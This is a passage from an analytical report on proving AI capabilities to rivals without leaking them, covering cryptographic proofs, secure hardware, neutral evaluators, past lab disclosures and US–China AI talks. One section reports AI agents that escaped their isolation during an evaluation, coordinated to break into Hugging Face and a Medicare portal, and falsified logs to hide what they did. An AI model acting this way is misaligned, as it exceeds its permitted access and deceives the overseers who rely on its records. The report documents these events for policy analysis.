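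Each of these proofs reveals a little about the weights, so they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights completely. A 1,000-question test would use about a twentieth of that number, so A would need to budget the total number of proofs it gives, as with differential privacy.

Anthropic's FlashProve (2026) hides the weights and works with a much larger model, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg reports that FlashProve processes about 111 tokens a second on one processor. At that rate, a thousand questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about two and a half hours. Each proof normally covers only the next token, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. Song (2026) estimates in *FlashProve-Next* that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary eight-processor server needs to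 read the same text.

Checking only part of the computation takes less work. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a method that produces proofs in milliseconds, but the proofs include some of the model's weights. Song, an independent researcher, proposes spot checks that keep the weights hidden. With the default settings, however, a cheat could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer, for example with text written by human specialists, and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth of the tokens would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

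B might also want evidence that A trained the model itself. Proofs of training exist, but *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports results only for models with up to 13 billion parameters.

Most of these systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes some of its answers. In Solberg's version, the most likely token matches the original model's about 86% of the time. Song objects that the proof therefore covers a modified model rather than the one customers use. Song's objection matters less for A, because if the modified model can break into B's software, A has the capability it claims.

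A larger problem for A is that the proof hides the model but not its answers. If an answer is a working break-in, B can use it to repair the flaw. A could instead prove in zero knowledge that it knows an input that triggers the flaw, without revealing the input. B would learn that its program was vulnerable but would have to find the flaw on its own. In 2023 Santiago Cuéllar and colleagues used a system called Cheesecloth to produce such proofs for known flaws, including Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software.

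### Inspecting a secret and then forgetting it

A proof is useful only if B knows what to ask. Stephenson and colleagues propose letting a buyer's software agent inspect the whole secret inside a trusted execution environment, part of a computer that isolates a program even from the computer's owner. The computer's chip can also produce an attestation, a signed record of which program it is running.

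In an NDAI agreement, the buyer gives its agent a spending limit and the seller gives its agent the secret. The seller's agent shows the secret to the buyer's agent, and they negotiate a price. If both accept, the program releases the secret to the buyer and the payment to the seller. Otherwise it deletes everything, and the buyer learns only that there was no deal.

Suppose the secret is worth 40 to the seller alone and 100 if the seller and buyer reach a deal. In Stephenson and colleagues' model, the two sides split the extra 60 equally, so the buyer pays 70. Without the secure hardware, the seller would reveal nothing and keep only 40. The arrangement can still work if the agents make some mistakes, because the spending limit prevents a large overpayment and the seller's agent can refuse an offer that is too low.

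Current AI agents may not use the protection. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten language models to act as the seller's agent and scored how much of an invention each disclosed on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the agent learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not secure | 0.30 |
| It was secure, with no check | 0.45 |
| It was secure, and a check passed | 0.47 |
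| It was secure, but a check failed | 0.09 |

In Bottazzi and Park's experiment, every model disclosed less after a failed check than after an unchecked claim. A successful check made seven models disclose more and three disclose less, so agents might disclose less even when the hardware works properly. The experiment ran outside real secure hardware, which would have hidden the agents' replies from the researchers.

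*Conditional Recall* represents this kind of deletion as a pill that makes people forget. It returns to the American agent who wants to sell a list of spies to the KGB:

- The KGB pays through an intermediary before it sees the names, and keeps the seller in custody.
- It reads the list and checks the names.
- If it is satisfied, the seller keeps the money and leaves.
- If it isn't, the KGB takes the pill. The seller then returns the money through the intermediary, and the KGB releases him.

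The KGB gets a refund only after it has forgotten the names, so it can't keep both the names and the money. The seller can't profit from a worthless list, because he stays in custody until he returns the money. After a sale, the KGB can also make him take the amnesia pill so that he can't sell the names to anyone else.

*Conditional Recall* applies the same idea to war. Each country sends a general to inspect the other's bases. The generals negotiate the likely outcome of a war, then forget what they saw. A software agent in secure hardware could take the general's place. It might examine A's whole model, tell B only that the model could break into most of B's grid software, and delete everything else it learned.

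But if A wants to deter B, B has to remember that A has the capability, and would therefore also remember that such a capability is feasible. A buyer who rejects an idea has no further use for it, so the buyer can forget everything.

### Revealing only in return for a commitment

A might also refuse to reveal its secret until B has committed to a response. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) shows how this could prevent a war. In the paper's example, B offers A a share of disputed territory, and they fight if A refuses. B doesn't know whether A's army is strong or weak. If A lets in B's inspectors to prove that its army is strong, the inspectors will also discover a weak point that B can attack.

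As an invented example, suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting a war. A has a 70% chance of winning if it is strong and 30% if it is weak. B thinks there is a 60% chance that A is strong. A safe offer of 0.6 would satisfy either type and leave B with 0.4. B does slightly better on average, at 0.44, by offering only 0.2 and risking a war. A strong A would then fight and get 0.6 on average.

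A wouldn't gain by proving its strength. B would raise its offer to 0.6 but also attack the weak point. If that attack reduced A's payoff by 0.15, A would end up with 0.45, so A stays silent and they fight.

Both sides do better on average if A can disclose on the condition that B commits to offering A a share equal to its exact chance of winning and to leaving the weak point alone. A strong A then gets 0.7 and a weak A gets 0.3, each 0.1 more than before. B's average rises from 0.44 to 0.46 because it no longer loses anything to war.

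DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine computer programs that read each other and reveal information only to a program that will keep the bargain. They prove that, with such commitments, for any efficient outcome that each side prefers to what it could get by refusing, some equilibrium achieves it. They present such programs as an ideal that current systems can't meet. A program can withhold a file or a payment, but it can't make a government keep a promise about how it uses its air force.

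A zero-knowledge proof or an information barrier could let A prove its strength without exposing the weak point, and then A wouldn't need the commitment.

### Neutral evaluators

The low-technology alternative is for people trusted by both sides to test the model and tell B the result. In the hiring example, a trusted examiner also let a competent agent collect the full value of her proof with a single test.

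Developers usually train public models to refuse requests to attack software, so A would have to give the evaluators a version without these safeguards. It would also have to provide the tools and instructions that get the best results from the model, enough computing power to run the tests, and records detailed enough to rule out human help. The evaluators wouldn't need to take the weights away, because they could work at a site that both sides guarded, on machines with no outside connection, and leave with only their report.

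B would have to supply realistic targets, perhaps including its own grid software. In a cryptographic proof, A sees B's questions, so it might learn something about B's defences. An evaluator could hide B's targets from A and A's methods from B.

Finding someone neutral is harder. The UK AI Security Institute has tested advanced models, but China would have little reason to trust an agency of a close American ally. A smaller country such as Switzerland or Singapore might be more acceptable, but its government would also have uses for a powerful cyber capability and might depend on one of the rivals for trade. The International Atomic Energy Agency has experience with confidential inspections but isn't an AI laboratory. Whoever did the work would need enough expertise to spot a trick and a strong reason to keep the secret.

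The rivals could instead test each other's models, much as Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants. B's own experts would then be present at the tests, which would make the result more convincing but leak more information.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* judges evaluations a harder area for cooperation than verification research, which can often be limited to claims that both sides already know about. Its example is the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. The observed country can inspect the aircraft beforehand or provide its own. An evaluator's report could limit detail in a similar way, by stating whether A's model passed an agreed mark without giving its score.

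### Where the techniques can fail

The two sides usually have to trust different things, because B fears deception and A fears leakage.

| Technique | What B has to trust | What A has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron comparison | The reference warhead is genuine | B can't read the preloaded detectors |
| Information barrier | A hasn't rigged the box | The box keeps and sends no record |
| Cryptographic proof | The software rejects false proofs | The proof hides the weights |
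| Secure hardware | The attestation is genuine | Nobody can read the secret from the chip |
| Neutral evaluator | The evaluator is honest and skilled | The evaluator is discreet |

Even a perfect proof covers only the property B asked about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift, receives proof that the seller's product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline, and then discovers that the product is an elephant. B could make a similar mistake by asking whether A's model can break into a copy of B's grid software. B might overestimate the threat, because operators of the live grid might notice the attack and stop it. B could also underestimate the threat if the model's greatest strength was something B hadn't thought to test.

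Full inspection by a software agent reduces this problem, but it depends on the hardware being secure. *Conditional Recall* lists attacks that have extracted secrets by observing a chip's timing or memory use patterns. Physical access makes theft easier. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract keys that Intel's chips use for attestation. With such a key, B could pretend to be running the agreed program while copying A's secret.

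Stephenson and colleagues accept that secure hardware can protect only secrets below a certain value. They suggest dividing the secret among chips from several providers, so that stealing it would require several providers to collude. This works if the providers expect to lose more in penalties than they could gain from the secret. A seller with a more valuable secret should disclose only part of it. For a capability that could decide a war, the gain might exceed any penalty, and no court could make a government pay one.

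A rival may also distrust equipment it didn't build. Song points out that attestation shifts trust to the chip's manufacturer. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so China might suspect that the United States had a backdoor into their chips. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* suggests that rivals develop verification tools together, but warns that one side could use the work to plant a backdoor of its own. Publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws would make planting one riskier. Even so, inspectors who visited a data centre to check the equipment could learn about its chips and security systems.

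### How many steps are worth taking

These techniques can reduce the leakage from each test, make a pass more convincing, or both. Suppose they reduce the leakage in the jigsaw example to 2 points per test, and that ruling out human specialists cuts a bluffer's chance of passing from 30% to 5%. The table shows how many tests A should take if it weighs belief and leakage equally and allows for a 5% chance of failing each test.

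| Leakage | Bluffer's chance of passing each test | Best number of tests | B's belief if A passes them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw pattern | 30% | 2 | 71% |
| 2 points per test | 30% | 4 | 96% |
| Jigsaw pattern | 5% | 1 | 83% |
| 2 points per test | 5% | 2 | 99% |

A can justify taking more tests when each one leaks less, and needs fewer when each one gives stronger evidence. The last row assumes that no bluffer has a trick that works every time. If one in a hundred bluffers had such a trick, perhaps a way to exploit a bug in the proof software, B's belief couldn't rise above 96% however many tests A passed.

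The leakage figures also leave out the feasibility leak, which none of these techniques can remove, and the work of agreeing on equipment or evaluators. A does much of that work before the first test, so once testing starts, A has more reason to continue until B is persuaded.

The best number of tests also depends on how B makes its concessions. If B makes one before each test, as in the hiring example, smaller steps work better when each test leaks less know-how. A competent agent should split her proof into two tests if each leaks know-how worth 0.05, but into five if each leaks 0.01.

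If B will concede nothing until it is convinced, A has less reason to split its proof into stages. A could let B choose a hundred targets for a single session and report only whether the model broke into at least ninety. B would get the evidence of many tests from one answer, without seeing which attacks had worked.

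## AI capability disclosures since 2019: what they proved and what they leaked

AI laboratories have released a model in stages, published results from a model they kept private, and let outsiders test a model that few people could use. They were usually trying to convince customers, investors and other researchers rather than a hostile government, but their competitors saw the same evidence.

### GPT-2 in four stages

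In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text. It published a paper and sample outputs, including a news story about English-speaking unicorns that it had picked from ten attempts. But at first it released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the other three over nearly nine months.

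| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The number of parameters, or weights, roughly measures a model's size. The credibility scores come from a Cornell University survey that OpenAI reported with the final release. That release doubled the model's size but raised the score by only 0.19, so the August version had already shown most of what the largest could do.

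Anyone could run the released versions of GPT-2, and few people disputed that it wrote fluently. OpenAI had more trouble proving its claim that the model was dangerous. In November 2019 it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the danger was small or that the staged release had prevented misuse, and nobody could tell which from the release alone.

Rivals gained most from the first of GPT-2's four release stages, which revealed most of how to build the model. OpenAI's February paper explained the model's design and how to collect similar training data from web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.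 OpenAI released the original eleven weeks later.

### o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI revealed much less about o1, which it announced in September 2024. It had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a competitive American mathematics exam, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o, and included graphs showing that o1's accuracy improved with more training and more time to think. OpenAI kept the details of its training method secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

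Customers could try a preview of o1 the day OpenAI announced it, 12 September 2024, so they didn't have to rely on OpenAI's scores. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later, and the full version, R1, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a maths exam OpenAI had also used to test o1, and that the latest version of o1 scored 79.2%.

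DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on its training, which made its capability claim easy to check and gave rivals nearly everything they needed to build on the model. Investors took the claim seriously. A week after the release, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

R1 arrived 130 days after o1, which might suggest that o1's release revealed to rivals that such a model was feasible. DeepSeek's paper credits o1 as the first model to improve reasoning by lengthening the chain of thought. Competitors could also see from OpenAI's graphs that spending more on this kind of training would improve results, which they might otherwise have needed expensive experiments to learn.

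There is also good evidence that DeepSeek had started this work before o1. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1. After R1 came out, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. The most plausible leak is that o1 encouraged DeepSeek to put more people and chips into the work. Only DeepSeek's internal records could show how much time this saved.

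### A restricted model that a rival soon matched

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and gave access only to selected organisations. The UK AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated network attack, and the model completed the whole attack in three of ten runs. The institute is a government body with its own experts and no product to sell, so its result was much better evidence than Anthropic's own scores. But with only ten runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

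Most people couldn't test Mythos Preview themselves, so they had to decide whether to trust Anthropic and the institute. Anyone who remembered the warnings about GPT-2 had a reason to be sceptical. The institute's test made it harder to dismiss the restriction as marketing, at least for people who trusted the British government.

The restriction kept the weights and most of the model's outputs away from competitors, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the result in May, one month after Anthropic's announcement. That is too little time to plan, train and test such a model, so OpenAI must have been far along in developing it before the announcement.

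### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that humans can solve completely. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

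The foundation, which runs the benchmark, had checked both scores, so the disagreement was over what the scores proved. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The foundation treated 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, and said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence. The technology news site The Next Web ran the headline "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model".

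A researcher comparing models would want the standard score, because every model gets the same help. A state worried about an attack would care more about the higher score, because its enemy would use whatever software worked best. A cryptographic proof of the model's answers wouldn't settle which harness was fair, so the discloser and recipient would have to agree on the harness before the test.

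A score on its own leaks little, but publishing both scores gave rivals a hint, because the 37-point gap suggested how much they might gain by improving their own memory software. The scores didn't reveal how OpenAI had achieved the improvement.

### Mathematics from an unreleased model

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

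The Lean proofs are hard evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions. They don't show whether the model worked without human help, how much each result cost, or how often the model failed. Mathematicians must also check that each formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, and judge whether the result is interesting.

The large number of manuscripts makes a bluff less plausible. A team of specialists might write one impressive proof and credit it to a model, but 722 manuscripts would require many specialists, all of whom would have to keep quiet. Someone who accepted that the model had written them could still be unsure about its success rate, which would be about 72% if it had attempted 1,000 problems but less than 1% if it had attempted 100,000.

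Rivals got 722 examples of the model's work, but not the model or its training method. They also learned that a model could produce such mathematics in bulk, so this disclosure had a feasibility leak too.

### What a lag can show

Rivals usually catch up quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models. In July the UK AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

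With lags this short, a laboratory can lose only a few months of lead time by disclosing a capability. It also has less reason to prove the capability if the advantage will be gone before the laboratory can use it in a negotiation.

A short lag doesn't show that disclosure helped a rival catch up. Suppose a rival would need 12 months to build a model without help, and it finishes four months after the announcement. It may have started eight months before the announcement and learned nothing from it. If it started on the day of the announcement, the disclosure may have saved it eight months.

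Laboratories also read the same research, hire from the same group of people and use similar chips, so they may make the same advance without copying one another. OpenAI revealed far more about how it built GPT-2 than about o1, yet the public replication of GPT-2 took six months, while DeepSeek's R1 followed o1 in a little over four. But two recent graduates replicated GPT-2 on donated computing time, whereas by 2024 well-funded companies were competing to build better models. Measuring the effect of disclosure would require comparing capabilities that laboratories announced with similar ones they kept secret, and few outsiders know about the secret ones.

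Disclosure helps a rival more directly through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) trained an existing model on worked solutions from one of Google's reasoning models and tested it on 30 competition problems. The original model solved 8. It solved 11 after training on 1,000 randomly chosen solutions, 15 after training on 1,000 carefully chosen ones, and 16 after training on all 59,000. So the leak grows with the number of outputs, but a rival that chooses well can get most of the benefit from relatively few. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek using distillation. OpenAI had made this harder by hiding o1's raw reasoning, which would have been the most useful part to copy.

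### Being honest about accidents

Laboratories have also disclosed capabilities they didn't mean to demonstrate. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that can act on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the agents also tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs.

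OpenAI published a technical report in August, alongside independent reports by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The reports made OpenAI look careless, which is one reason to believe them. They also proved something about its models' hacking abilities that might be hard to prove with a benchmark, because no company would stage an embarrassing break-in at another company to impress customers. But anyone who believed the reports also learned that large groups of agents could coordinate an attack.

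OpenAI's openness about the attack is weaker evidence of its honesty than it might seem. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Even a company that preferred secrecy might have invited independent investigators once the attack was public.

An OpenAI agent also breached a portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI was late in telling the Australian government.

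An invented example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a laboratory is reliably candid. The laboratory commissions independent reports on a public incident, which a candid laboratory would do 90% of the time and an evasive one 60% of the time, so the observer's confidence rises only to 60%. It then notifies a victim late, which a candid laboratory would do 20% of the time and an evasive one 70% of the time, so confidence falls to 30%. If the laboratory had instead promptly reported an incident that nobody else knew about, which a candid laboratory would do 90% of the time and an evasive one only 10% of the time, confidence would have risen from 50% to 90%.

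### From laboratories to states

Rival states already treat companies' demonstrations as evidence about governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research showing that after AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the world's best Go players, Chinese military experts saw the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power. An American laboratory that shows customers a new model may therefore also be disclosing capabilities to China on behalf of the United States, whether or not the American government wants it to.

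If a state disclosed an AI capability, its rivals would probably learn that it was feasible and replicate it quickly, as companies' rivals have, because a government's AI programme would draw on the same researchers, chips and published methods. A secret military programme might be harder to match than a commercial one, but fewer outsiders would be able to confirm its government's claims.

Companies' ways of convincing people work less well between rival states. A customer can test a chatbot by using it, but state A wouldn't let state B experiment with a cyber weapon. Companies release new models every few months, and users soon find out whether their claims were accurate, but B might never learn whether A's threat to its power grid had been real. A company can earn money from a model while rivals copy it, whereas A may get nothing from its disclosure unless B changes its behaviour.

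### When knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer

A successful demonstration may change how carefully both sides develop the technology. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, modelled two states that are competing to build a powerful but dangerous technology. Each state has a research capability, x, and chooses how much to invest in safety, s, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. A's chance of winning is

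e^(mk_A) / (e^(mk_A) + e^(mk_B)),

where m measures how decisive the race is. If m is 0, each side has an even chance whatever it does. If m is 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%.

The winner uses the technology, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both sides. For each state, winning safely is worth 1, a safe win by the rival is worth 1 − η, and a disaster is worth 0. The term η represents enmity, so the higher it is, the more a state minds losing to its rival.

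Revealing both states' capabilities can make the race safer or more dangerous. They compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but if they are close, each has a strong reason to cut corners on safety.

The table shows both effects in an extreme case with invented capabilities between 0 and 2. The state with the better performance always wins, and each state considers losing as bad as a disaster (η = 1). Under Emery-Xu and colleagues' formulas, a state that knows only its own capability sets its safety at half that capability. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1.

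| Capabilities of the two states | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk if both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.9 | 0% | 90% |
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 50% | 90% |
| 1.0 and 0.2 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 70% | 50% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

In the first row, the leader is so capable that it would normally take no risks, but it abandons most of its safety work when it learns that its rival is only 0.1 behind. In the third row, the leader learns that it can be more careful than it thought.

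Public knowledge is more dangerous on average here because the race is completely decisive. When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners, and public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' illustration, the switch happens at about m = 6. They also find that the race is at least as safe when states don't know even their own capabilities, because states then can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

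The danger increases if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Suppose neither state in the model knows its own capability, η is 0.9, and the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's. Each state then invests only 55% as much in safety as it would if only the winner's safety mattered, unless it was already investing the maximum. This may apply to AI laboratories, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test rather than after a release.

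In the model, what a state learns about its rival doesn't improve its own technology, so the model leaves out leakage. It also assumes that both states' capabilities become public at the same time, but A might demonstrate its capability without learning anything about B's, and so may not know whether the demonstration will reveal a wide gap or a narrow one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of several of these situations. In October 1957 Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force also thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build more missiles. In 1961, when it had 40 intercontinental missiles, it discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. Khrushchev's bluff had provoked a build-up that left the United States with more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

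The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957 demonstrated a real capability and revealed that the race was close. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority, but he sped it up after Sputnik, and the United States launched a satellite less than four months later. South Africa instead built its nuclear weapons in secret. It assembled its first in 1979 and five more by 1990, and did not set off a race with its rivals.

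These examples fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it rather than test it. South Africa's neighbours may have lacked the means to race, and American leaders had political reasons to respond to Sputnik regardless of how close the two programmes were.

People may also respond badly to learning that they are behind, according to the main result of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). The result is tentative because it came from unplanned analyses. The race was also short, and the experiment studied risks to the players rather than to everyone else. But the result suggests that a large gap might not lead a rival to compete less, even though the model predicts it would.

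### Proving restraint as well as strength

If a state convinces a rival that it will soon have a decisive advantage, the rival may attack before then. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines four kinds of costly signals that the United States could send to reassure its rivals. Costly signals are actions that a state with bad intentions would be less willing to take.

| Signal | When A pays | Example | Weakness if A expects a decisive advantage |
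|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect B's sovereignty | A dominant A may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money on mobilising troops | An aggressive A would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad | An aggressive A would pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its promise | Placing assets in escrow | The deposit may need to be enormous |

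Sunk costs fail to show that a state is restrained, because an aggressive state gains more from avoiding an early attack. Suppose avoiding the attack is worth 30 to a restrained A and 100 to an aggressive A, which plans to dominate B later. A restrained A would pay at most 30 for a signal that prevented the attack, and an aggressive A would pay the same, so B learns nothing from seeing A pay. Paying in instalments doesn't change this if A has to keep paying whether or not it tries to dominate B.

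Escrow is more promising because it works like the inventor's bond. If an aggressive A would gain 100 by dominating B, a deposit worth 120 would deter it. But the gains from dominating another great power might be larger than any deposit A could make, and somebody would have to hold the deposit where A couldn't seize it. A's intentions could also change with a new government, or once A became powerful enough to act without fear.

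The United States might not have to overcome all of these problems. Its rivals may be unsure whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use that advantage to threaten their survival. Suppose rival B puts these probabilities at 50%, 50% and 40%, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. B then sees a 10% risk that all three are true. If it would attack only when the risk exceeded 15%, it would hold back.

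A needs to provide more evidence of restraint as its proof of capability becomes more convincing. Suppose that proof raises the first two probabilities to 90%. The risk to B becomes 32%. To bring it back to 15%, A would have to persuade B that the chance of A abusing its advantage was less than 19%, rather than 40%.

A could try to make abuse impossible, for instance by building models that refuse to help attack other countries. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and B would have to believe two things that are hard to check: that the models it knows about refuse, and would still refuse after A modified them, and that A has no secret model without the restriction. *Demonstrating Restraint* concludes that probably no single measure would be enough, but that several together might be, particularly if B was already uncertain about A's capability.

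### What verification would expose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States and China should agree not to race for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. They assume for the sake of argument that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. On that assumption, they argue, the race itself could start a war, increase the risk of losing control of the AI, and give whoever controlled the AI too much power at home.

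They call the situation a trust dilemma. Unlike a player in a prisoner's dilemma, each state would rather hold back if its rival does too, and races only if it expects its rival to race. Reliable verification could solve the problem, because a state that knew its rival was holding back would have no reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman think this verification would be feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and wouldn't yet be part of the wider economy. Arms control has tended to succeed under these conditions. Claude Mythos Preview is a reason for doubt, because a company built it as a general-purpose model and its hacking skills came with its other abilities. Inspectors couldn't identify a military capability like this just by looking for data centres that do no civilian work.

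The inspections might also reveal too much. To rule out a secret project, B might have to track most of the powerful chips in A's territory, and knowing their locations would help B choose targets for an attack. If B also had to examine A's models, it might learn how to build its own. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off. A limit on very large projects would be easier to check than a ban on a particular skill, because inspectors could measure electricity use and count chips without looking inside the models.

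*The Manhattan Trap* also complicates the case for public knowledge of capabilities. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can race without seriously risking war only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, if it can keep the project secret, or if its rivals believe they can still win. A might remove all three conditions by demonstrating a decisive lead. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, such a lead makes development safer because both sides feel less pressure to cut corners, but the model doesn't include the risk of an attack. A large lead could therefore make an accident less likely and an attack more likely.

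### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun talking about AI but haven't announced any exchange of information about what their most advanced models can do. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China confirmed the talks and the channel (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). The Greek news site InfoCom noted that the announcement didn't specify which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (*ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

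Experts who spoke to VOA expected the two governments to notify each other of incidents, not cooperate on technology. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country might trigger a notification. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and they would also have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

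Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described a more ambitious plan on 10 November. He expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each side would learn how the other tests for dangerous capabilities, but not necessarily what those tests found.

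Sharing safety methods can be fairly harmless. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* cites permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental explosion, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

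AI doesn't always allow such a clean separation. Training models on human judgements of their answers, which developers do to make them safer, has also made them perform better. A government that explained how it tested a model's knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons might have to reveal sensitive information about those weapons.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but no written statement from the talks included this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain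 chip row*).

TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would check that the other was keeping humans involved. Neither has publicly defined what counts as a major military action or said how much human involvement would be enough. Each country is therefore relying on the other's word about systems it can't inspect. A country could have a human approve every decision in a public exercise and then let software make the decisions in a real operation.

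Days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies could rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne reported that Bessent argued that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that wants to stay ahead has little reason to help its rival understand how its best models work.

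The incident channel is the most likely of the measures under discussion to build a reputation for honesty. If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, China could compare the American notice with what its own investigators found. The notice would reveal something about what the agent could do, but the hospital's records might already show most of it. Prompt notices could gradually earn trust without either country having to demonstrate a model. A late notice, like OpenAI's to Australia, would erode trust, and China would have more reason than Australia to suspect the delay was deliberate.
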